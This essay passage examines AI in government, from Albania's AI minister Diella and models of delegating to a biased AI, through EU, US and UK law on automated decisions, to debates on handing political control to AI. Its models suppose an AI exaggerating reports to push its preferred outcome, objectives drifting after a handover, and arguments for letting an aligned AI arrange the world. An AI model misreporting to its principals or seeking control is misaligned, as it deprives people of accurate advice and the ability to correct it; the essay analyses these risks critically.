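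An AI can also have influence without a title. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, gives examples from courts and legislatures. In 2023, a Colombian judge used AI to help make a ruling, and Brazilian lawmakers passed a law written entirely by AI. A fifth of US state legislative staff later reported using it. Judges may have no duty to disclose that they consulted an AI, so the public can know less about an untitled advisor than about Diella. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already governed *with* AI but won't be fully governed *by* it any time soon.

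### Speed, cost and consistency

Most stated reasons for giving AI a role are practical. Rama promises businesses faster procurement, lower costs and less bureaucracy. Albania's economy minister gives similar aims in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Nevada's officials hope their benefits tool will save referees hours of writing.

These savings can be real, but their value depends on what the office wants to speed up. Schneier and Sanders describe a programme in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, that pays companies to use AI to identify and reject "wasteful" treatment requests. Human clinicians review the refusals, but the companies still earn more when they prevent more spending. Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could instead minimise the time patients wait for approval. Efficiency is therefore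 an incomplete reason for using AI unless the government also says what it wants to do more efficiently.

Consistency is valuable where officials treat similar people differently. Diella's recorded speech to parliament promised decisions free of prejudice, favouritism and nepotism. A program that applies one rule can avoid some of the variation between generous and strict officials. But if the rule is wrong, the program repeats the error in every case, as Michigan's claimants discovered. A department of inconsistent officials will at least get some cases right, and the differences between their decisions may reveal that something needs correcting.

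### Can an AI prevent corruption?

Rama's main argument for Diella was that it would help fight corruption. He said that Diella never sleeps, needs no pay and has no personal interests, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. The argument is a serious one in Albania, where procurement is a recurring problem. The country ranks 80th out of 180 in Transparency International's corruption index, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). Software cannot benefit from a bribe, and a system that scores every bid by published criteria would leave dishonest officials less room to favour their friends.

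People still write the criteria, supply the data and maintain the software. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and there is no sign that anyone has used the platform to break the rules.

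The investigation shows why "incorruptible" is the wrong word for Diella, though it doesn't prove that Diella is corrupt. Suppose a ministry runs 500 tenders a year, each with its own panel. A criminal group that wants to win them all has to influence 500 panels. If a single program scores every bid, the group needs to influence only the technician who can change how the program weighs price against experience. Automation can therefore make each decision harder to corrupt while making one person in the system far more valuable to bribe. Records that the technician can't tamper with would help, because an auditor could look for a suspicious change in the program more easily than for 500 private conversations.

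### Competition and appearances

Gwern's argument concerned firms that compete by removing people to gain speed, but countries can also compete for attention. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to reduce corruption first. MIR Online regards Diella's appointment as a shortcut that makes the country look modern without the harder work of reforming its institutions. A digital expert in Tirana told the news agency EFE that Diella is an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name, and that so far it does little more than promote the government.

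Appearances explain the title "minister" better than efficiency does, because a government can use software to speed up paperwork without presenting it to parliament in traditional dress. Similarly, a company's directors can read an AI's analysis without giving it a seat on the board. Organisations can use a formal title to show investors and voters that they take AI seriously, and they give up little by granting one if the system has no power.

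Giving an AI a formal title can also help politicians avoid blame. Green worried that agencies would blame a human reviewer for an algorithm's mistakes. A politician with an AI minister might blame the algorithm for a decision that people made. Albania's court left legal responsibility with the official who holds the power, so that excuse would fail in law, but voters might still accept it.

### When delegating beats taking advice

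There is also an economic reason to delegate, even when an official knows that the expert's aims differ from hers. It comes from two papers written long before anyone proposed an AI minister. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the official asks a biased expert for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) compares asking for advice with handing over the decision.

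Suppose an official has to decide how much to spend on a bridge. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million euros. An AI knows the right amount, but she doesn't. Her loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the right amount. The AI's objective is similar, but its preferred amount is always *b* million euros higher than the right one, perhaps because its designers rewarded it for bridges that never need repairs.

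If she decides without advice, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates to the AI, it overspends by *b* every time, so her loss is *b*².

Advice is more complicated because she can't trust any exact figure the AI reports. Suppose b = 0.1, which means the AI's preferred spending is €100,000 too high. If she believed its reports, it would report figures 0.1 too high. If she then subtracted 0.1, it would add another 0.1, and so on.

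She can trust a vague one. Suppose the AI reports only "small" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. She then spends the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The AI gains nothing by misreporting. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, it would like to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both of her choices. Below that point it prefers the result of reporting "small", and above it the result of reporting "large". Her average loss is

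(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

If she delegates, the AI consistently overspends by €100,000, but her loss is only 0.1² = 0.010. That is less harmful than having only two amounts to choose from.

| The AI's bias (*b*) | Loss if she decides without advice | Loss if she takes advice | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
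| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegating is better whenever the AI can give useful advice. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even a vague report is no longer believable, so asking for one is pointless. Delegating is still better than deciding without advice until *b* is about 0.29. At 0.30 she should keep the decision, although she will make it badly without useful advice.

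Dessein found that, in general, an official does better to delegate a decision to an expert than to ask for advice when their conflict of interest is small compared with how much she doesn't know. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, partly because the expert starts proposing what she will accept. This may be a weaker argument against giving a human the final say than it seems, because the official in this model knows only the range of the right amount and so has very little to judge a proposal by.

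Taking advice leads to a loss only because the AI has a reason to exaggerate. If the AI truthfully reported the right amount, regardless of how the decision-maker would use the report, she could spend exactly that amount and lose nothing. Bengio and his colleagues hope Scientist AI will report truthfully in this way. An honest advisor would therefore remove this argument for delegation, and the only remaining reason to delegate would be to save the time she spends on the decision.

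### Delegating with a limit

At b = 0.3, the official seems to have a choice between two bad options, with losses of 0.083 and 0.090. She can do much better by delegating up to a limit. Suppose the AI may spend whatever it likes up to €700,000. When the right amount is below 0.4, the AI overspends by 0.3 as before. When it is above 0.4, the AI runs into the limit and spends 0.7, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Her average loss is

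0.4 × 0.3² + (2 × 0.3³) / 3 = 0.054

The limit works because it restrains the AI most where its preferred amounts are highest, while still letting her use the AI's information about cheap bridges. She only has to know roughly how biased the AI is and make sure it can't change the limit, so she doesn't have to inspect any particular proposal.

The choice between an AI that advises and one that rules is too simple for much of what governments do. Governments already give human officials different levels of authority depending on the size of the purchase, letting a junior manager approve small ones alone and sending large ones to a committee. Albania could similarly let an AI award contracts for office paper and have people award those for motorways.

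### What the model leaves out

The official in these examples knows the size of the AI's bias, but nobody knows it for a language model. Suppose nine AIs in ten have no bias, the tenth is always biased towards spending €1 million too much, and she can't tell which kind she has bought. The average bias is still 0.1, but her expected loss from delegating is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. That is ten times the loss from a known bias of 0.1 and worse than deciding blind. A limit of €1 million would reduce the loss to 0.033, so limits matter even more when the bias is unknown.

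The model also leaves out disasters such as a bridge collapse. Its worst outcomes are bridges that cost somewhat too much or too little. At b = 0.1, delegating avoids about 0.021 units of harm per decision compared with taking advice, where one unit is the harm from missing the right amount by €1 million. Suppose a person who took part in every decision would prevent one disaster in every 10,000 decisions. Delegating would then be a mistake if a disaster did more than about 208 units of harm. A collapse that killed people could easily exceed that, and years of good results might give no warning of it.

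Finally, the official makes one decision and the story ends. A real government that delegates may find it hard to take the decision back. Suppose a software update either leaves the AI's bias at 0.1 or raises it to 0.5, with equal chances, and that she soon finds out which. These are her average losses for each decision after the update:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| She delegates and can take the decision back | 0.047 |
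| She only ever takes advice | 0.057 |
| She delegates and can't take the decision back | 0.130 |

In this example, delegation is the best arrangement if the official can reverse it and by far the worst if she can't. An official considering an AI should therefore ask both how well it performs and how she would run the office without it. The imaginary central bank that came to rely on BoB had no workable way to run without it.

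This conflicts with the argument about corruption. Governments make central banks independent partly to stop themselves from cutting interest rates before an election, and that commitment is credible because a minister can't easily break it. An AI doesn't restrain a prime minister who can switch it off whenever he dislikes its choice of contractor, but if he can't switch it off, nobody in his office can stop it when it goes wrong. The usual solution is to let somebody else, such as a court or an independent auditor, switch it off. Albania's decrees made Rama himself responsible for running Diella.

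### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, applies the economics of delegation to AI and drops the assumption that the decision happens only once. An organisation gets a recommendation from its AI and another from a reference process, a method it has already tested independently. It then acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

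The weight α is the AI's share of authority. At 0 the organisation ignores the AI, and at 1 it follows the AI completely. Suppose the AI would spend €800,000 on a bridge and the ministry's engineers would spend €400,000. With α at 0.25, the ministry spends €500,000. α rises if the AI's forecasts prove accurate and falls if they get worse, which returns control to the engineers without anyone having to declare an emergency.

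In setting α, Dixon separates how confident the AI sounds from how reliable it has been, so an AI that only reports more confidence should gain little authority. This precaution is sensible because the cadets at West Point readily trusted an advisor described in the survey as well tested.

Dixon compared this method with five simpler rules in simulations, including a fixed share of authority and a confidence threshold. When the AI was consistently poor, a rule that moved straight towards the reference process did best. Dixon's method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. That is encouraging, but the method was designed to maximise the same score that Dixon used to judge all six, so the simulations don't show that a ministry would make better decisions with it.

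The method also works only for choices that people can average. A ministry can spend an amount between two recommendations, but it can't average two bidders for a contract. For a tender, α would have to mean something else, such as the share of contracts that the AI may award alone.

Above all, Dixon's method requires the reference process to keep working. The ministry has to keep paying engineers to make their own estimates, even in years when the AI does better, because otherwise it has no process to return to. The engineers' pay is part of what governments hope to save by using AI.

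## How does the law tell a recommendation from a decision?

Dixon's method can give an AI any share of authority from none to all, but most laws on automated decisions treat a decision as made either by software or by a person. Special duties apply if software made it, but usually not if a person did. These laws work least well in an office where a person signs all of the software's recommendations and changes almost none of them.

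A hypothetical city lends residents money for home repairs. A private company scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay, and the city treats a score below 40 as a warning. An official sees the score with the rest of the file and decides whether to lend. Last year 200 applicants scored below 40, and she refused 194 of them. She had the formal authority to approve any of them, but the score may have largely determined her decisions.

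### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Read literally, the word "solely" excludes the city's refusals, because an official signed each one.

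The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that reading much harder to rely on in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a German court asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score itself.

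The CJEU applied three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The court held that this word is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

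The score was therefore a decision in its own right wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

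On this reasoning, the company that scores the city's applicants is very probably making automated decisions, since the official refuses 97% of low scorers. It is less clear whether her own refusals are automated too. The court held that the score was itself a decision, made before any bank employee was involved, so it didn't have to say how much work an employee must do for a refusal to count as hers. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives the ruling a broader reading, in which human involvement at the bank makes no difference if staff almost always follow the score. EU guidelines on Article 22 similarly treat a rubber-stamp approval as no human involvement, according to Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making*.

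A score that counts as a decision can still be legal. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In each case the person must be able to have a human intervene, give her view and contest the result. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes how regulators have since applied these rules. Austria's authority prohibited one scoring practice in a case about the credit agency KSV1870, but accepted that an energy supplier could justify automated decisions when taking on customers. Hamburg's authority fined a company that had not properly explained its automated rejections. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, uses the SCHUFA ruling and national cases to argue that organisations can meet these duties only with AI whose workings they can explain.

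Verfassungsblog points out that, under the ruling, the same score counts as a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but only as information if the bank weighs it with other evidence. This creates a problem for SCHUFA, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't know how every future customer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already works somewhat like this, because it requires agencies to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the score is used.

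### Plans to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a paper from a digital rights group, objects to two of the changes. One would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The other would let an organisation call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

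The second change would let the imaginary city replace its loan official with an automated system and still rely on the contract exception. At present, the city would struggle to argue that automation is necessary, because an official did the job last year. Applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but EDRi fears that this right would become a formality.

Member states have resisted part of the plan. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. But a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still contained the looser reading of "necessary" and added that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. The old Article 22 applies for now. The Council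 settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but as of late November, talks could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Regulating the system instead of the decision

The EU's AI Act avoids asking who decided. It sorts AI systems by what they are for and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, a list that includes systems for scoring people's credit and for judging their eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can escape these duties if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

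- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The last item looks like the gap the CJEU had just closed, since a scoring company could say it only prepares the lender's assessment. The Act prevents this with a rule that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a credit score is a profile. The city's scoring system would therefore be high-risk even if the official always ignored it, and nobody would have to measure how much she relied on it.

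The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, take a similar position on human review in general. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes them as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a reviewer can't change the software's purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the exemptions don't apply to a system that is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This would stop a company from splitting a benefits assessment into several small programs and calling each one preparatory.

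The exemption still depends heavily on the provider's honesty. Freshfields explains that providers can themselves declare a system not high-risk, although Hogan Lovells says they must assess the system and document that assessment before putting it on the market. A regulator may not look at the assessment until after something has gone wrong.

Article 14 then requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. These duties allow the overseer to disagree with the system, but they don't make her likely to do so.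 The city could buy a system with a clear display and an easy override, train the official well, and find that she still refuses 194 people out of 200.

None of this helps someone the city refuses today. SCL's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys, begin on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant duties begin, an applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

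### Scores in American courts and agencies

In *State v. Loomis*, the best-known U.S. case on the question, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS risk scores but limited how they may use them. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

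The Wisconsin court and the CJEU were both concerned with scores that determine the outcome, but they used different evidence. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks usually respond to low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on a trial judge's assurance, at a later hearing, that COMPAS had not changed the sentence in one case. A judge who followed the score in 97 cases out of 100 could give the same assurance in each of those 97, perhaps sincerely.

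Federal agencies work under a broader test. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to adopt basic safeguards, including testing, an impact assessment, trained operators and a way for people to appeal. If the imaginary lender were a federal agency, the score would almost certainly count as a principal basis for its refusals, though the memorandum sets no percentage threshold.

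Mark and Morison argue that since 2024 the United States, the EU and China have all softened their rules on algorithms to favour innovation. The EU's delay fits that pattern, but the American memorandum fits it less well because the Trump administration kept the words "principal basis" from the Biden-era guidance it replaced.

An early draft of rules from California's privacy regulator covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, which would have included most advisory AI. The regulator narrowed the final version to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use this technology for important decisions, such as hiring, must tell people about it, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

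The rules apply to businesses, not public bodies, and they exclude much of the data that federal banking and credit-reporting laws already cover. Suppose instead that a company scores job applicants and a manager rejects 194 of the 200 with low scores. The company falls outside the rules if the manager knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rules don't specify how often she must change it. If she rarely does, that might be useful evidence that she isn't really reviewing anything, but a company with good training records and a written procedure would have a strong defence.

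California's separate rules on employment discrimination cover systems that make *or facilitate* a decision about a job. A hiring score could therefore count as advice under the state's privacy rules and still expose the employer to a discrimination claim.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new provisions in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

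This wording addresses nominal human sign-off more directly than the GDPR does. If the imaginary city were British, the official's name on the letter would not be enough, and her near-total agreement with a profile would count against her. But the Act also reduced the consequences of a decision being classed as automated. An organisation can now generally automate significant decisions as long as it informs people, hears their side, offers human intervention and lets them contest the result. Stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Britain has therefore already adopted something close to the conditional permission that EDRi opposes for the EU.

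| Rule | What has to be shown | Can the official's review take the score outside the rule? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The score plays a determining role | Yes, if she doesn't draw strongly on the score | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act | The system is for a listed use | No, if it profiles people | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
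| *State v. Loomis* | The score determined the outcome | Yes, if the judge gives independent reasons | Applies in Wisconsin courts |
| US federal memorandum | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Only if it makes the score a minor factor | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
| California privacy rules | The technology replaces human decision-making | Yes, if she is informed, reviews the case and has authority | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
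| UK data act | No meaningful human involvement | Yes, if her involvement is meaningful | In force |

### How would anyone prove it?

Tests of actual reliance, such as the CJEU's, fit the problem better than a rule that checks only whether an official signed the decision, but they are much harder to apply. The 97% refusal rate doesn't prove that the official relies on the score. If the scores are accurate, a careful official who never saw them might refuse 190 of the same 200 people.

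Better evidence would come from applicants near the cut-off. Someone who scores 39 poses almost the same risk as someone who scores 41, so an official who reads the files should treat them much alike. If she refuses six of the ten applicants just below 40 and five of the ten just above it, she seems to be using judgement. If she refuses all ten below and only one above, the cut-off probably determines her decisions. Ten people on each side is a small sample, so an auditor would want several years of records.

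The city could also test her directly by mixing into her work 40 closed cases whose outcomes it knows, each with a wrong score attached. She is a real check if she notices 30 of the errors, but not if she notices only two. The test measures the same thing as the share of harmful proposals stopped in the earlier veto calculation, which is what should matter legally.

An applicant with a refusal letter can't do any of this, because she sees only her own score and outcome, while the city has the other 199 cases. The CJEU avoided this problem because the German court had already established how banks behave. In most disputes, someone must first establish how the decision-maker behaves, and the burden usually falls on the person with the least access to the records. A reliance test would be easier to enforce if offices had to keep and publish these figures, or if offices with a high rate of agreement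 had to prove that their review was real.

An office can also manipulate a simple agreement rate. If the city told the official to approve one in ten low scorers at random, her refusal rate for them would fall to 90%. The city's lawyers could then say that she no longer followed the score in almost all cases, even though she would be exercising no more judgement than before.

Formal tests, by contrast, are easy to check, but they reward an office for paying someone to sign. That can leave applicants worse off than if the software openly made the decisions and they had a good way to appeal. Suppose 30 of the 200 low scorers deserved a loan. The official spends three minutes on each file, or ten hours in all, and rescues six of those 30. If the software refused all 200 and 20 people appealed, she could spend half an hour on each appeal in the same ten hours. If 15 of those 20 deserved a loan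 and she recognised 12 of them, the appeals would rescue twice as many people as her review of every file did. But if only five of the deserving applicants appealed, the appeals could rescue at most five. In Michigan, notices went to a mailbox that claimants might never have opened, which shows how easily people could miss the chance to appeal.

The AI Act's approach is the easiest to enforce of those in the table, because a regulator can establish what a product is for without studying how people use it. However, it also covers some systems that don't influence anyone. Its high-risk duties concern how companies build and use a system, so breaching them doesn't by itself overturn a particular refusal, and a person who wants her loan reconsidered still needs a rule that governs individual decisions.

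### Deciding in advance what to delegate

All these tests classify an arrangement that already exists. Caputo instead asks which governance tasks people should hand to an AI in the first place, and takes his answers from the American law on agencies. He writes about the governance of AI itself, but most of the rules would also suit a city with a loan fund.

When Congress gives an agency power, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. On "major questions" of great political or economic importance, courts also expect Congress to have granted the power explicitly. Caputo concludes that a delegation to AI should have a similarly specific and limited purpose, and that some matters may not be suitable for delegation at all, such as the thresholds at which an AI's risks become critical. People would design these thresholds themselves, or closely instruct and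 oversee an AI that did.

For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, including one that defined the agency's powers. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024 because, as Caputo describes it, it gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. The equivalent for AI would be that a system never has the last word on what its instructions allow. This matters most for an optimiser, which would score better under a generous reading of its limits.

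Some review has to remain after the delegation, so the agency must still give real reasons, consider the evidence and hear public comments. The reasons must be the ones it had at the time, not better ones it invents when somebody sues. People who stand to lose an essential benefit also have procedural rights. Caputo extends this last point to computing power. If access to AI becomes as necessary to ordinary life as a benefit payment, companies or governments may need to publish rules for sharing it out, and users may need a way to enforce them.

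For the city, an intelligible principle might be that the score may only estimate the chance of repayment on loans of up to €10,000. Councillors would decide themselves who the fund is meant to help. Residents could comment on the scoring system before the city bought it. The rule about true reasons would do the most to expose a nominal signature. If the official refused a man because he scored 38, her letter would have to say so, and he could then challenge the score. She could not write "insufficient income" instead to make the refusal sound more like judgement. The rule binds agencies, not judges passing sentence, but a similar rule for judges would have made *Loomis* a harder case, because the trial judge gave the assurance about the sentence after imposing it.

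A requirement that stated reasons be the real ones could be easier or harder to enforce against software than against people. Nobody can directly check whether an official's stated reason was her real one. Caputo hopes that researchers who study a model's internal workings, or monitor the reasoning it writes out, could eventually provide a stronger guarantee that its stated reasons are real than human agencies ever have. Those methods are not yet reliable enough to do so, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal in seconds.

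Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law is in upheaval and often doesn't fit the problems of AI. The difference between what people keep and what they delegate is also slight in places. He lists critical risk thresholds among the matters that may need to stay with people, yet he would let an AI work out the threshold for testing a new model. The difference is mostly that an accountable human might accept or reject the AI's figure. If that person accepted 97 figures out of 100, a court would find it as hard as in the case of the city's official to tell whether anyone had really decided, and would need the same kind of evidence.

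## Should people ever hand political decisions to AI?

Caputo would keep the most important decisions about AI with people, or at least let a person reject the AI's answer. Some people who build AI instead expect humanity to let AI systems take control of its future, and a few would welcome that. Both views are called handoverism. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes his definition of the term from *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, which holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, whose objectives match what people want, might serve those interests best if they were in control.

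### What AI rule could offer

Alexander describes five versions of a handover, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the "God" version. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction, and he asks why they shouldn't tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was fully aligned.

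Other supporters base their case on AI's competence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that they compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, if an AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, they think refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. But a passenger still tells the car where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, while much of politics is a dispute about which goals to pursue.

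A defender of AI rule can also point to better forecasts, less corruption, promises that outlast an election and agreements between rivals. Better forecasts don't require handing over decisions, because a minister can read an AI's forecast of flood damage and still decide what to do. Software can reduce corruption without ruling, for example by flagging suspicious bids for officials and journalists to investigate.

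Long-term promises are harder to keep when an AI can only advise. Suppose a flood barrier takes 20 years to build and is useless until it is finished. Elections fall in years 4, 8, 12 and 16, and each brings a 20% chance that a new government cancels the work. The chance of finishing is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a cautious government may never start. An advisory AI can only repeat its advice to each new government, whereas an AI that controlled the money could keep paying. But it would also keep paying if voters had good reason to stop, for example because the town behind the barrier had moved inland.

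The best argument for giving AI direct authority is that it could enforce agreements between rivals. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a dangerous weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build it, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each country gains 1 by building, so both build and end up with 1 each. An honest advisor to either government would have to admit that building is in its interest. An AI with the power to stop construction in both countries would leave each of them with 3.

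The two governments would be taking a risk, though. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the AI turns out to be misaligned and costs each country 100. Handing it the power is worthwhile only if

3(1 − p) − 100p > 1

which means *p* has to be below about 1.9%. Nobody can currently show that for an AI powerful enough to enforce such an agreement. The AI would also need only the power to block one kind of weapon, which is a long way from arranging the world as it sees fit. Human inspectors working under a treaty might do the same job, if both sides trusted them.

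### The right to decide

None of these benefits would give an AI legitimacy, meaning the right to decide rather than the ability to decide well. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund rejects an old argument for rule by experts. He accepts that some political outcomes are better than others and that some people know more about which are better, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable person living under it could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

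John Danaher applied this argument to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms. He focuses on legitimacy rather than the usual worries about privacy. He argues that when public decisions depend on systems whose reasoning people can't follow, the people who live under those decisions lose the chance to understand them and take part in them, even if the decisions are good. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either will succeed without sacrificing other things people value about making decisions together.

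When he was writing, language models could not yet explain themselves in fluent prose. Their explanations answer him only if they give the real reason and people can follow them. A citizen who loses her home to a new railway can challenge the claim that the line will carry 40,000 passengers a day. If the real reason is a calculation that no human can follow, she can challenge only the simplified version the AI gives her.

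Self-government might also matter for its own sake. In a column translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein of the New York Times asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China by far the world's leading power. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they could never get their power back. Klein thinks AI's promoters are offering a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

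The example is useful because it guarantees prosperity, which helps isolate the objection to losing control. But some Americans would refuse because they distrust the Chinese government or dislike losing to a rival, reasons that have little to do with self-government. Giving the power to a friendly country with an excellent record would be a better test. Probably fewer people would refuse, but many still would.

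Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 defending what he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that humans built civilisation, which justifies their continued control of it. The Salient's critic agrees with the conclusion but thinks Ball doesn't explain what makes human rule good. The critic also objects that Ball's remedies, which include restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, would leave most people with little say. The objection is serious because people can lose self-government to a small group of humans as well as to a machine. Ball himself, in *These Parchment Barriers*, calls the concentration of power the largest long-term risk from AI, since rulers with automated armies and offices would no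 longer need the public's cooperation.

### Could people vote for it?

If legitimacy comes from consent, a country could hold a referendum on AI rule. An AI that people had chosen and could dismiss at the next vote would have a much better claim to authority than one that a company installed. Voters already accept unelected central bankers on similar terms.

A permanent handover of political decisions to AI is different from one that voters can reverse. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery in the name of freedom, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A similar argument applies to an electorate that votes never to vote again. Even a unanimous vote would bind people who weren't yet born. Constitutions bind them too, but later generations can amend most of them.

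Permanence also makes errors more serious. Suppose an AI is perfectly aligned on the day it takes power, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that its objective drifts away from what people want. After a century, the chance that it has drifted is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An elected government is far more likely to go wrong in any given year, but voters can remove it a few years later.

A better AI would remove some of these objections and leave others untouched.

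| Objection to AI rule | Would a good enough AI answer it? |
|---|---|
| It will make mistakes | Mostly, if it makes fewer than people do |
| Its objective may be misaligned | Yes, but people also need a reliable way to tell |
| Nobody can follow its reasons | Only where the real reasons are simple enough for people to understand |
| People could not undo an error | Only if it gives power back when asked, and then people keep the final say |
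| It has no right to rule | No, though a vote that people can reverse might |
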